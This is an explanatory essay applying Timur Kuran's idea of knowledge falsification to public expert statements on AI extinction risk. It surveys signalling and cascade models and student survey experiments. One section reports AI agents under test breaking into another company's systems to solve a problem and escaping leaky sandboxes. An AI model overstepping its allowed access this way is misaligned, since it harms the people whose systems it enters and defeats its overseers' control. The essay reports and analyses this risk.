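# Knowledge falsification and the public record on AI risk

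## What knowledge falsification is and why it matters for AI risk

Knowledge falsification occurs when perceived social, economic or political pressure leads people to misrepresent what they know or believe to be true. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term in his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*. He argued that these misstatements do damage well beyond the original conversation, because people who hear them can come to believe them. This matters for the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI because students, journalists and policymakers have few ways to judge that risk themselves and rely largely on what experts say in public.

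One example comes from Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on AI. In a question-and-answer session published in June 2024 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, Hinton said he actually put the existential threat from AI above 50%, but added, "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less." He instead gave a figure of 10 to 20%, which took into account the opinions of everybody he knew. Later that year the Irish Examiner reported, in *'Godfather of AI' shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity*, that Hinton saw a 10 to 20% chance of human extinction within three decades, up from an earlier 10%. A reader who believed the report would conclude that this was Hinton's own reading of the evidence, and would have no reason to suspect that a few months earlier he had described his own impression as more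 than twice as high.

Whether Hinton falsified anything is less clear. Someone who respects his colleagues' judgement ought to move some way towards them, and on that reading 10 to 20% was his honest view, all things considered. Or he may have disliked standing so far from his peers. His words fit both readings, and he said them on camera, which is a poor way to hide a belief. The questions also differ a little, since the METR remark set no time limit. (In the same month, according to BNN Bloomberg's *50-50 chance that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024), he gave even odds in public on something else again, AI becoming smarter than people.)

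Even when an expert defers to colleagues in good faith, people learning from him lose information. Suppose three experts privately put the risk at 60%, 10% and 5%. A learner who averages their views gets 25%. If the first expert defers to the other two and announces 15%, the average drops to 10%, because she now counts the other two experts' views twice, once directly and once through him.

### Kuran's terms

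Kuran began with preferences. In a passage quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, his book defines a private preference as what a person "would express in the absence of social pressures", a public preference as the one he conveys to others, and preference falsification as choosing a public preference that differs from the private one. Similarly, private knowledge is what people actually believe and understand, and public knowledge is what they convey. Neither has to be true, so a researcher who privately believes an error but publicly endorses the correct view has still falsified her knowledge.

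Hiding a preference usually means hiding the knowledge behind it. An engineer at an AI company might want a launch delayed because a safety test went badly, but not want to be seen as an obstructionist, so she tells a meeting that she supports the launch. When somebody asks about the test, she calls the result inconclusive, because describing it as she understands it would let her listeners work out what she really wants. She could instead admit the bad result and argue that the launch is commercially necessary, so hiding a preference doesn't always require hiding knowledge. Her false account of the test goes into the minutes, and colleagues who weren't at the meeting will rely on it after her stated preference has stopped mattering.

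How much people misrepresent their views depends on what they stand to gain or lose. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who reviewed the book for The New Republic, describes Kuran's speaker as weighing how much she wants the outcome itself, how her words will affect her reputation, and the satisfaction of saying what she thinks. Sunstein found this psychology crude, objecting that some people enjoy defying convention and find disapproval rewarding. His objection matters for AI because a bleak forecast can lower a speaker's standing in one circle and raise it in another.

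The other distinction, from Kuran's *The Unthinkable and the Unthought* (1993), is between hard and soft beliefs. Hard beliefs rest on direct observation, inference and analysis, while soft beliefs rest exclusively on social proof, which means taking the apparent beliefs of others as evidence. A researcher who ran an experiment has a hard belief about its result, but a senator who believes the result is alarming only because two witnesses said so has a soft one.

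Soft beliefs allow falsification to spread, and Kuran's article describes two mechanisms. The first works within a generation. People who doubt an accepted view keep quiet or claim to believe it. Others, who judge by social proof, hear almost no dissent and come to believe the view themselves. They then repeat it sincerely, so the next listener finds still more people who seem to agree. At this stage the doubt is what Kuran calls unthinkable, meaning that some people hold it but dare not voice it.

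The second mechanism works between generations. People tend not to think about matters that their predecessors treated as settled, and newcomers learn only what their elders felt safe to pass on. Once the last private doubters are gone, their doubt becomes unthought. In Sunstein's example, a person who has never heard that women should have the same schooling as men may well never think of it.

Once past falsification has shaped what people believe, everyone can sincerely agree, and an anonymous survey would find no gap between private and public views. The absence of a gap therefore doesn't by itself show that a field's beliefs were formed without falsification. Kuran expected the process to go furthest where people take most of their knowledge from others, where no dissenters keep the alternative in circulation, and where outside influences are weak. AI meets the first condition but not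 the second today, since prominent researchers argue in public on both sides. Whether students in earlier decades met the same variety of views depends on what their teachers and textbooks told them.

### Neighbouring cases

Knowledge falsification requires a speaker who believes one thing but conveys another because of pressure. Much of what outsiders find suspicious in the AI debate lacks at least one of these three elements.

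In honest disagreement, each side says what it believes. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, has "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). They cannot both be right, but both may be sincere. People can also change their minds without misrepresenting what they believe. Hinton once sincerely forecast that general-purpose AI would take 20 to 50 years, and later said 20 or less.

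LeCun also called Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, "deluded". If that charge of self-deception were correct, Amodei would be passing on a mistake in good faith. But self-deception is harder to separate from falsification than the definitions suggest. Sunstein notes that holding a belief others find offensive or stupid is distressing, and that people sometimes relieve the distress by changing the belief. A person can therefore start out falsifying and end up sincere, without being able to say when the change happened.

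In other cases, a speaker leaves something out. Under lawful secrecy, people withhold what they are entitled to keep private. For example, CBS News reported Anthropic's disclosure that it had not shared its model Claude Mythos 5.1 with security bodies outside the United States. People can also stay silent without any such entitlement, as when an employee keeps a worry to himself for his employer's sake. Fortune (2023) reported in May that Hinton had left Google so that he could talk about AI's dangers without considering the effect on the company. Kuran treats silence separately from falsification because a falsifier pretends to hold a belief, which a silent person does not do. An example of selective emphasis is an October article in Fortune (2023) that named the labour market as Hinton's biggest worry about AI, a few lines after mentioning that he had signed a statement on the risk of extinction.

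Several of these mislead a learner even though nobody lied. Silence probably misleads her most, because she cannot see it and may assume that nobody is worried if nobody gives a warning. Selective emphasis gives her true statements in the wrong proportions, and self-deception gives her a false statement that the speaker sincerely believes. Secrecy does less harm when the company announces it, because she then knows that something is missing. If she never hears about the secrecy, it affects her just as silence does. A changed mind misleads her only if someone keeps quoting the old view, and honest disagreement only if she hears just one side.

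Ordinary error can also misinform the public. Scripps News, in *'Gambling with our lives'*, gave Hubinger's estimate as under 10%, the reverse of what he wrote. The summary at the head of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) attributed an estimate for "this decade" to Anthropic "researchers", when Hubinger had given his personal view of the next ten years. A misinformed public is therefore weak evidence that experts misstate their beliefs, and showing falsification requires evidence about the speaker.

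### Why beliefs about AI risk are mostly soft

AI risk here means the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI, including loss of human control and human extinction. The central worry is unintended loss of control. AI agents, which are programs that act with some independence, may take dangerous or illegal steps to reach the goals people set for them. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, to solve a problem. The danger would grow as people hand over more decisions and as systems surpass human abilities, unless researchers solve the alignment problem, the problem of making such systems reliably behave as people intend. Hubinger says that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve it for superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than the smartest people. He also says that the risk from today's models is low, and Financial Express,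 in *'AI could kill all humans'*, stressed that the worry concerns future systems.

That makes the claim nearly impossible for a learner to check. The systems do not exist yet, there is no past frequency of extinction to count, and much of the relevant evidence is held inside a few companies. Even a public incident does little to settle the question. De Agostini (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* that LeCun thinks the agents in the Hugging Face break-in did exactly what they were told, that the sandboxes meant to contain them had holes, and that such incidents are entirely preventable. A journalist with no training in the field can hardly choose between that reading and the alarming one except by deciding whom to trust. Published estimates of the probability of catastrophe range from 0%, from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, to 99.9% or more, from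 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and they do not all define catastrophe the same way.

The experts' estimates are also partly soft. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to the International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He openly based his earlier estimate of 10 to 20% partly on what his acquaintances thought, so a learner who adopts it holds a soft belief that rests on another partly soft belief.

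### Three links and two directions

Applied to AI, Kuran's argument has three steps. First, experts' public statements differ from their private beliefs. Second, this skews the public record or makes it less informative, where the record is the papers, testimony, reporting and teaching material from which outsiders learn. Third, those learners fail to correct for the problem. No step guarantees the next. A few experts may shade their views while so many others speak frankly that the record hardly suffers, or readers may know that the record is badly skewed and adjust for it.

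Readers can correct for some kinds of misreporting but not others. If every expert announced exactly half the risk they believed in, someone who knew this could double each figure to recover the expert's real estimate. But if they all announced 10% whatever they believed, no correction would work, because the figures would no longer depend on the experts' beliefs. Formal models of learning from misreported beliefs make this distinction precise.

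People may understate AI risk in public or overstate it. Kuran's theory does not favour either direction, because it holds that speakers shift towards whatever their audience rewards. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after earlier work at OpenAI, alleged that people in the industry understate the risk. In a post quoted in the Khaleej Times article *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Coxon left before his shares in the company vested, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, so he had little to gain from exciting investors. But he named no one and published no conversations. CBS News also noted that top executives at both companies had already said publicly that AI might threaten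 humanity, so if they do soften their views, they do so only in part.

The opposite suspicion is that warnings advertise a product's power, or invite rules that only large companies can bear. Newspapers raised it in 2023, when the heads of several AI companies signed the extinction statement. LeCun says he worries more about such regulatory capture than about extinction, but he also calls talk of AI killing everyone the worst marketing campaign imaginable, which conflicts with the idea that warnings help sell the product. He has an interest in the dispute, as the founder of a company that is betting on a different kind of AI. None of this shows that any particular warning was insincere, since a company can profit from a fear that its chief executive really has.

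Coxon's contrast between the press and private talk also needs care, because conversation among colleagues at an AI company is not private in Kuran's sense. Kuran's private belief is the one a person would express with no social pressure at all, and colleagues exert social pressure too. Where they see worry as the mark of a serious researcher, someone might overstate his fear to them and tell reporters something closer to his real view. Sunstein raised the related objection to the whole framework that even people's most private opinions are partly shaped by the people around them, so the private version is not necessarily the truer one. A gap between what an expert tells colleagues and what he tells reporters is evidence that he is adjusting what he says to one audience, but it takes further evidence to establish which.

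## Models of how misreported beliefs mislead later learners

Suppose that 40 of 100 AI experts privately think AI could well cause a catastrophe, and that half of the 40 hide it. The public record then shows 20 worried experts. A reader who knows that half of all worried experts hide their view can double the 20 to get the right number. Usually she knows much less. If she knows only that the hiding rate is between 0 and 75%, the true number could be anything from 20 (nobody hides) to 80 (three in four hide), and rereading the record will not narrow the range.

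So far the pretence runs only one way, but some unworried experts may also claim to be worried because their colleagues or funders respect worry. If up to a tenth of unworried experts might do this, the bottom of the range falls from 20 to about 11, since nine of the 20 public worriers could be pretending. Pretence in both directions can also cancel out. If 20 of the 40 worried experts hide their worry and 20 of the 60 unworried ones feign it, the record still contains 40 worried experts, which is the correct total. But it is wrong about the views of 40 individuals, which matters to a reader who trusts some experts more than others.

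### When a reader can undo the distortion

Braghieri, in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission*, works out when a reader who understands the social pressure on a speaker can correct for its effect on what she says. The speaker holds a private position on a numbered scale and announces a number in public. She gains esteem if the audience infers that her position is high, but suffers psychologically if she misstates it. Esteem matters more to her when the topic is sensitive, when more people will hear her, and when she cares more about her image. If the topic and audience together put little pressure on her, she tells the truth. Above a threshold of pressure, some people misreport, always towards the position that earns esteem.

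How much information a reader loses to misreporting depends on how much speakers differ in their concern for their image. Suppose that concern about AI is measured on a five-point scale, that nobody's true view is a 5, and that everyone cares equally about their image. Braghieri shows that there can be a stable pattern in which everyone at 2 or above adds one point. A reader who understands the pattern takes a 4 to mean 3 and a 5 to mean 4, and so learns what each speaker believes. But if some people care about their image and others don't, a 4 may come from a frank person at 4 or an image-conscious person at 3, and the reader can't tell which from the statement. Braghieri proves that when people vary in this way, any misreporting destroys some information. He calls this scrambling and distinguishes it from pooling, where people with different views all make the same statement.

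Scrambling makes individual beliefs harder to recover than averages. If a reader knows that half the experts add one point, without knowing which half, she can correct the average by subtracting half a point, but she cannot correct any single expert's report. A survey of several hundred researchers can therefore remain useful despite misreporting that would make a hearing with two witnesses unreliable.

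Braghieri finds that the pattern in which everyone exaggerates equally fails a standard game-theory test for ruling out implausible outcomes, unless some of the audience takes statements at face value. Exaggeration that careful readers can undo may therefore depend on other readers believing it. He also shows that social pressure can occasionally add information when people use the same words differently. In his example, speakers with quite different positions all honestly choose the same word, so the audience learns nothing from it. If pressure leads some of them to choose another word, the original word becomes a better sign of who holds the highest position. This could plausibly happen with AI risk, since researchers who call the risk "substantial" may well mean anything from 2% to 30%, but Braghieri doesn't claim that it is the usual case.

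### Honest advisers with reputations to protect

Braghieri's speakers want esteem for its own sake, but Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, showed that an adviser who cares only about good decisions may also misstate what she knows. His leading example is a social scientist who has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. She isn't racist, but a racist would give the same advice, so if she gave it, the policymaker would doubt her on every later question.

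The same structure applies to AI. A minister must decide how strictly to regulate it, and the risk is equally likely to be grave or small. His adviser has imperfect evidence about which it is. She may want what he wants, or she may be biased and want strict rules whatever the facts. After he decides, he learns how grave the risk was and revises his opinion of her, and they face a new decision together.

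Suppose a decision-maker starts with even odds that his adviser is unbiased, her evidence points the right way three times in four, and a biased adviser would always warn him. Morris's formulas imply that if she honestly warns him and is right, her reputation falls from 50% to 43%, because a biased adviser is more likely to warn him than an unbiased one. If she warns him and is wrong, it falls to 20%. If she reassures him, it rises to 100% whatever happens, since only an unbiased adviser would do that. She therefore has a reason to reassure him falsely now so that he will believe her when he makes a later decision. Morris proves that when the later decision matters enough compared with the present one, her advice conveys no information.

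The direction depends on what the listener suspects. A minister who suspects AI experts of working for the companies gives honest ones a reason to overstate the danger. In AI both suspicions are common, and Morris considers that case too. If advisers can only say yes or no, opposite suspicions offset each other and the honest adviser can tell the truth. With a finer range of answers, he expects statements to cluster in the middle. Experts who fear looking like either doomsayers or lobbyists might then give moderate estimates while holding extreme ones. (They might also give moderate estimates because they hold moderate views, so a cluster is not evidence by itself.)

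Morris's result applies only to "soft" information, meaning an expert's unverifiable judgement. If the adviser could later prove what evidence she had seen, concern for her reputation could keep her honest. Reputational pressure is therefore much less likely to distort the result of a safety test that others can rerun than an estimate of the probability of extinction. The minister also understands the adviser's incentives, so he learns less from her, but his beliefs are not wrong in any particular direction on average. If policymakers consistently underrate AI risk, Morris's mechanism alone cannot explain it. Policymakers still have reason to care about advisers' reputations, because wanting a good reputation also restrains biased advisers and helps to expose them. Morris finds that this benefit can be larger or smaller than the harm.

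Experts do not always give in to this pressure. *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness* (Chen and Ishida, 2014) starts from the observation that professionals and experts often say things that seem politically incorrect.

Morris built on an informal argument about whole communities. *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse* (Loury, 1994) starts from the premise that the people most faithful to a community's values are usually also those who most want to stay in good standing. If the community shuns anyone who says certain things, loyal members avoid saying them, and those who still do are disproportionately disloyal. Listeners are therefore right to suspect someone who makes an offending remark, which keeps the arrangement stable without anyone organising it.

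Loury illustrates this with American universities in the 1980s, when activists demanded that they sell their shares in companies operating in South Africa. Some college presidents doubted that this would help black South Africans, but the most visible proponent of that argument was the apartheid government. A safety researcher who thinks a proposed pause on AI development would backfire has a similar problem, because companies that would lose money from a pause make the same argument. So does an engineer with a narrow, technical worry about a model if her colleagues associate such worries with people they consider cranks.

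Loury thinks moderates go quiet first because extreme speakers mind the community's disapproval less, which makes the public debate look more polarised than opinion really is. This seems to contradict Morris's cluster in the middle, but Morris's adviser has to answer, while Loury's moderates can stay out of the debate. If both are right, a panel whose members must each give a number should cluster near the centre, and opinion pages, where anyone can decline to write, should mostly carry views from the two extremes.

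*Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*, a lecture by Loury (2026), reduces the speaker's choice to two quantities: the chance that a careful argument will persuade anyone, and how much she stands to lose if listeners take her for the wrong kind of person. Polarisation makes persuasion less likely and the potential loss greater. Speakers also address several audiences at once, and the harshest one determines how much they stand to lose. An AI researcher interviewed on television is also talking to her employer, funders and future colleagues. As in Kuran's account, people mistake the resulting silence for consensus, which discourages the next dissenter.

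### Rewards that distort a consensus even when everyone discounts them

A false consensus can also form when nobody misrepresents anything. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains how, using a model in which people choose one after another. Each has some private evidence and sees what earlier people chose, but not why. Suppose experts announce in turn whether AI risk is small or grave. The first follows her own evidence. The second does the same if his evidence agrees with her announcement, and tosses a coin if it doesn't. If both say "small", the third should say "small" even if her own evidence points to "grave", because the first expert certainly had evidence for "small" and the second probably did. The third expert's announcement then reveals nothing about her evidence, and everyone after her is in the same position, which is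 called an informational cascade.

If each person's evidence is right 70% of the time, these rules lead to a wrong consensus in about a quarter of cases, however many experts there are. An outsider may count a hundred independent judgements when only two of them are independent. If the experts had published their evidence as well as their conclusions, the group would almost certainly have reached the truth eventually. Bikhchandani and colleagues add that a cascade rests on so little evidence that a small amount of new public information can overturn it.

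In *Moral Inversion*, Gradwohl, Hillman and Spruk (2026) add a reward for endorsing one of the two claims. They had in mind historical injustices such as the Dreyfus affair, in which a French court condemned an innocent officer while the public applauded the real spy, but the model covers any pair of rival claims. Each person gains 1 for endorsing the true claim and an extra v, between 0 and 1, for endorsing the favoured claim, whether or not it is true. This expressive payoff, v, could stand for applause, a job or an easier life at work. Everyone knows the size of v and discounts other people's endorsements accordingly.

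The reward raises the bar for the unfavoured claim. A person endorses it only if the odds in its favour are at least k to 1, where

k = (1 + v) / (1 − v).

With no reward, k is 1 and she endorses whichever claim she thinks more likely. With v = 0.5, k is 3, so she endorses the unfavoured claim only if she is at least 75% sure of it.

The other ingredient is R, the strength of the best evidence any one person can have. R = 9 means that the strongest evidence is nine times as likely to turn up if the claim it supports is true as if it is false. Together, k and R determine when learning stops. Let the public belief be the probability of the unfavoured claim that anyone would calculate from the endorsements so far. If it falls to

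b = k / (R + k),

even the strongest private evidence for the unfavoured claim cannot persuade anybody to endorse it, and everyone endorses the favoured one. If it rises to

d = kR / (1 + kR),

even the strongest contrary evidence cannot stop anybody from endorsing the unfavoured claim. Endorsements carry information only while the public belief lies between b and d.

In the paper's benchmark case, the public belief always ends up at b or d. People who update correctly cannot expect their belief to rise or fall on average, so the average of the two end points, weighted by how often each occurs, must equal the belief they started with. If they started with probability p for the unfavoured claim, and q is the chance of a consensus on the favoured one, then q × b + (1 − q) × d = p, which gives

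q = (d − p) / (d − b).

When such a consensus forms, it is right with probability 1 − b. With R = 9, even starting odds (p = 0.5) and no reward, b is 10% and d is 90%. Experts then agree on the favoured claim in 10% of the cases in which it is false, and their agreement on it is right 90% of the time. Raising the reward v to 0.5 moves b to 25% and d to about 96%. Experts then agree on the favoured claim in 65% of all cases, including 32.5% of the cases in which it is false, and their agreement on it is right 75% of the time.

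| Reward (v) | How sure a person must be to endorse the unfavoured claim | Chance of agreement on the favoured claim when it is false | Reliability of agreement on the favoured claim | Reliability of agreement on the unfavoured claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 17.5% | 84% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 32.5% | 75% | 96% |
| 0.75 | 87.5% | 77.5% | 56% | 98% |

When v is 0.8 or higher, nobody's evidence is strong enough to outweigh the reward. Everyone endorses the favoured claim from the start, so the record contains no information about which claim is true.

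People in this model discount each endorsement by exactly the right amount, but they still end up with a worse record because the reward keeps the evidence behind the endorsements hidden. An outsider who assumed that nobody had a reason to favour the final consensus would also trust it too much. At v = 0.5, they would think it 90% reliable, when it is 75% reliable. A consensus that forms against the reward, however, deserves more trust than usual.

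### When a larger reward improves the record

The benchmark case depends on a condition that Gradwohl and colleagues call no delayed cascades. While the public belief is strictly between b and d, no single endorsement may push it to or past either boundary, though it can keep getting closer to one. The condition holds if stronger private evidence is never more common than weaker private evidence.

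Without the condition, the result can reverse. In the paper's counterexample, each person has a test that is either 75% or 90% accurate, with a 5/7 chance of having the better one. At a reward of 3/7 (about 0.43), the first person endorses the favoured claim only if her test supports it. Everyone else can infer this, and her endorsement is strong enough evidence that they all follow her. At a reward of 7/13 (about 0.54), she would also endorse the claim if a 75% test pointed the other way. Her endorsement is then weaker evidence, so the people after her keep using their own tests, and a consensus on the favoured claim requires more evidence. The chance of false agreement on that claim falls from 16.3% to 15.6%, and the reliability of agreement on it rises from 85.7% to 86.3%. The larger reward improves the whole record, in the strict sense that the record is at least as useful for any decision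 someone might base on it.

These improvements are small, and a larger increase in the reward eliminates them. In the same example, raising the reward from 3/7 to 0.75 makes false agreement more likely and agreement on the favoured claim less reliable, as in the benchmark. The paper proves that a large enough increase always has these effects if the evidence is symmetric, limited in strength and continuously varying, and if people can still learn something at the start.

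Evidence about AI catastrophe probably fits the benchmark better than the counterexample. Most researchers have only arguments, analogies and experiments on today's systems, and decisive evidence is rare. The counterexample might fit better inside a company where many people have seen a striking test result. Their evidence would come in a few large pieces instead of many small ones, and a single public statement could settle the matter for everyone who heard it.

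### Running the model in both directions

Suppose the favoured claim is "the risk is small", perhaps because employers and investors prefer to hear it. With R = 9, even starting odds and v = 0.5, experts wrongly agree that the risk is small in 32.5% of the cases in which it is grave, but wrongly agree that it is grave in only 2.5% of the cases in which it is small. If the favoured claim is instead "the risk is grave", perhaps because alarm attracts funding, attention or the respect of worried colleagues, the two figures are reversed. A learner who knows which claim is rewarded should give less weight to agreement on that claim and more weight to agreement on the other.

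The symmetry disappears if people start out leaning one way. Suppose everyone initially puts the probability of a grave risk at 20%. With no reward, the benchmark formulas imply that when the risk is grave, experts wrongly agree that it is small about 44% of the time, because a few reassuring endorsements are enough to end the learning. If saying "small" earns a reward of 0.5, the starting belief of 20% is below b, which is 25%. No one's evidence can then change what they say, so everyone says "small" even when the risk is grave.

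If saying "grave" earns the same reward, experts miss only about 14% of grave risks, while false alarms rise from 1.6% to 7% of the cases in which the risk is small. The reliability of a consensus that the risk is grave falls from 90% to 75%, as before. Yet the overall share of wrong consensuses drops from 10% to 8.5%, because the reward keeps people listening to evidence of a grave risk that they would otherwise have dismissed too soon. This does not justify rewarding alarm, since at v = 0.75 the share of wrong consensuses rises to about 16%.

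So equal rewards for alarm and for calm can do different amounts of harm. In this example the reward for calm does more harm because it favors the view people already think more likely. If they had started 80% sure that the risk was grave, the reward for alarm would have ended all learning instead.

Nobody has measured v for AI experts. The model assumes that experts speak once, in a fixed order, and all face the same reward, but real experts speak repeatedly. An academic and a company employee also probably face different rewards, which brings back Braghieri's scrambling. The paper sets aside coercion and the suppression of evidence.

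### Views that nobody forms

Everyone in these models starts with evidence or an opinion. *Conformity Traps and the Formation of Independent Judgment* (Galindo-Silva, 2026) examines what happens when social pressure stops people from forming an opinion.

Galindo-Silva argues that people who want to judge an established practice for themselves have to keep exercising that judgement by asking for reasons, challenging premises and trying alternatives, even while the practice seems to work. Colleagues see the questions but not the motive, so they cannot tell diligence from hostility. They assume diligence when many people ask questions, but when few do, they suspect opposition and cooperate less with whoever asked, so fewer people bother to maintain their judgement. The same wish for approval can therefore sustain a group in which nearly everyone questions things or a group in which hardly anyone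 does. He calls the second a conformity trap. His running example is an investment committee, but the argument would also apply to a safety review at an AI company. If no one ever asks why the team trusts a particular test, the first person to ask looks like a troublemaker.

Independent judgement takes time to build, so a group inherits whatever level its members have kept up. Protecting dissenters immediately affects people who have kept their doubts quiet, but not people who have stopped thinking about the question. Those people's habits change only as they reconsider them or as newcomers replace them. Suppose that a tenth of a group reconsiders or is replaced each year, and that only 10% of members maintain independent judgement at the start. Even if everyone who reconsiders or joins takes up questioning, it takes six years for members who question to become a majority. Galindo-Silva finds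 that if the inherited level is low enough, the group cannot recover without outside help. At a middle level, recovery may depend on whether people expect others to start questioning too. Protection can do harm at first if the dissenters it frees are not yet competent enough to be right when they depart from routine.

This is close to Kuran's distinction between the unthinkable and the unthought, and Galindo-Silva credits Kuran with anticipating the idea informally. Galindo-Silva also cites real-world evidence that enforced passivity can outlast its cause. In that research, East Germans who had lived under denser Stasi surveillance were less active in civic life decades after reunification. Secret police surveillance is much harsher than disapproval from colleagues, so the finding is a poor guide to how strong the effect would be among AI researchers.

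Galindo-Silva also uses the model to show that if observers see a group under only one set of conditions, and don't know how often its questioning and dissent go on record or how much of it comes from outsiders with nothing to lose, they cannot tell whether its silent members are hiding a view or never formed one. In the example of the 100 experts, 80 are publicly unworried. An anonymous survey might reveal the 20 who hide their worry. It would not reveal another 15, say, who would be worried if they had ever examined the question, because they would sincerely answer that they are not.

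### How public alarm can outgrow the evidence

Memory, as well as rewards, can lead people to exaggerate a risk, as Kuran and Cass Sunstein described in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. When people repeat a fear they have heard, the danger becomes easier to call to mind and so more believable. Some repeat it because they take other people's belief as evidence. Others do so to avoid seeming callous or ignorant, and may be falsifying what they know. Activists, whom Kuran and Sunstein call availability entrepreneurs, can start the process deliberately by publicising a vivid case. One of their main examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State where they thought the alarm over chemical waste went well beyond the evidence.

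They were concerned that the cascade spreads through repetition, and people can repeat a false claim as easily as a true one. They did not claim that every such alarm is mistaken, since a campaign may draw attention to a real danger that people had ignored.

On this account, people could either underrate or overrate the danger from AI. Nobody can remember an extinction, so people should find the danger hard to picture and underrate it. But they can picture a film, or a news story about agents breaking into another company's systems. After a month of coverage, a reader may feel that she has learned of many incidents when she has read about one incident many times. Unlike the careful observers in *Moral Inversion*, she does not discount the repetition, so a reward for alarm could mislead her by more than the benchmark figures indicate.

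### Whether the theory can be wrong

Each of these models rules out some observations if the direction of the pressure and the relevant audience are fixed in advance. This weakens the objection that the theory can explain anything because private beliefs are unobservable. The objection does succeed against anyone who decides which way the pressure ran only after reading the statements, since they can say that calm experts are hiding their fear and that fearful ones are performing it.

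In Braghieri's model, people misreport only towards the socially accepted answer, and they don't misreport at all when the pressure is slight. The model is wrong about any experts who sound more alarmed in front of an audience that clearly rewards calm than they do anonymously. Morris's model implies that an honest adviser never slants her advice towards the bias her listener suspects, so an expert whom everyone suspects of hype would not respond by exaggerating the danger. Loury's lecture implies that wherever speaking out would badly damage people's reputations and is unlikely to persuade anyone, people will stay silent or use stock phrases, and cautious dissenters will withdraw. He is mistaken if moderates in such a setting speak as freely as everyone else.

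Only some of the predictions in Gradwohl and colleagues' paper could be refuted. In the benchmark case, and for large enough increases in general, a bigger reward cannot make agreement on the favoured claim more reliable. Outside the benchmark, a small increase can make agreement more or less reliable, so an observer who knows nothing about the private evidence could fit the model to either outcome. Testing the paper's claims about reliability also requires knowing who was right, so for now they can be tested on laboratory games and older scientific disputes but not on AI extinction. Galindo-Silva's model rules out a quick recovery of independent judgement after a long period of stigma. It would count against the model if a group whose members had truly stopped forming views began producing informed dissent within weeks of a new policy to protect dissent. The availability cascade account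 would be weakened if public fear of AI closely followed new evidence and did not vary with the amount of coverage.

Private beliefs can also leave traces in private behaviour. Braghieri proves that if an audience learns more about people's private beliefs from one set of statements than from another, it also learns at least as much from the first set about any private behaviour that depends on those beliefs. A researcher can therefore compare public and anonymous answers without observing beliefs directly. The researcher randomly assigns people to answer a question publicly or anonymously, then checks which answers better predict what each person does in private, such as how they divide a donation. Braghieri ran experiments of this kind on students, which could have failed to find any difference.

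## Experiments on public statements and the people who read them

In November 2019 Braghieri asked about 300 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara how strongly they agreed with 15 statements, on a scale from 0 to 10. He promised a random half complete anonymity and gave the other half reason to suspect that fellow students might see their answers along with their names. Because the split was random, any systematic difference between the two groups' answers would be an effect of the possible audience.

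In a preliminary survey, he asked other students which answer to each issue was more socially acceptable on campus. They largely agreed on which side was more acceptable for ten of the statements, such as the claims that the government should pay reparations for slavery and that professors should have to give trigger warnings. The other five statements, on subjects such as import tariffs and the one-cent coin, served as a check, because an audience should matter little when neither answer would make others think much less of the person giving it.

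The pressure was mild. Braghieri told the public group that about 200 students in the next phase of the study would see individual answers, and that participants did not need to type in their names because the laboratory's recruitment system already had them. When he repeated the experiment at the University of California, San Diego in 2023, he also displayed each student's first and last name on the screen, according to the study's registration, *PC 3* (Braghieri, 2023). He never passed any names on.

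In the 2021 version of the paper, which covers only the first group of students, public answers were 0.24 standard deviations closer to the acceptable end of the scale than private ones. That is about half a point, or a quarter of the gap between the anonymous answers of liberal students and those of everyone else. Answers to the five neutral statements did not shift significantly. Students also wrote a few sentences about whether it is acceptable to disrupt a controversial speaker's talk. The public setting raised the share who defended disruption from 30% to about 40%, and an answer containing the phrase "freedom of speech" was five times as likely to come from the private group as from the public one.

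The estimated effect was smaller in a larger sample. The published 2024 paper adds a second wave at Santa Barbara and the San Diego wave, for a total of 1,699 students. In its appendix, Braghieri pools all three waves and leaves out one of the eight shared statements at a time. The shift is then between 0.12 and 0.14 standard deviations, about half the original estimate, with p-values from 0.04 to 0.07. No single statement shows a significant shift at the 5% level after he corrects for testing eight of them. The average shift across the eight was about a fifth of a point, compared with a gap of about 1.8 points between the private answers of Democrats and other students at San Diego.

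Moderates and conservatives accounted for most of the shift at Santa Barbara, and the gap between them and the liberals was one and a half times as large in private as in public. Public answers therefore understated the range of opinion on campus by a third. According to Orlando's *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, an account from Braghieri's university, the published paper finds the same pattern among independents and Republicans.

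### What the audience cost in information

A shift in answers does not by itself make them less informative, so Braghieri also compared how much mutual information the public and private answers carried. Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. On a campus where half the students are Democrats, an observer who knows nothing else about a student has a 50 percent chance of correctly guessing whether he is one. Hearing the student's opinion would remove all of that uncertainty if opinions revealed party perfectly, and none of it if they were unrelated to party.

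Braghieri checked the students' answers against facts that the audience could not have affected. Before the survey, each student said how much of a possible $100 prize they would give to a women's organisation. Two weeks after the survey, they could anonymously support a petition for compulsory sexual harassment training. According to the 2021 paper, public answers were 25 to 50% less informative than private ones about these choices and about students' political leanings. Orlando gives a range of 30 to 50% for the published paper.

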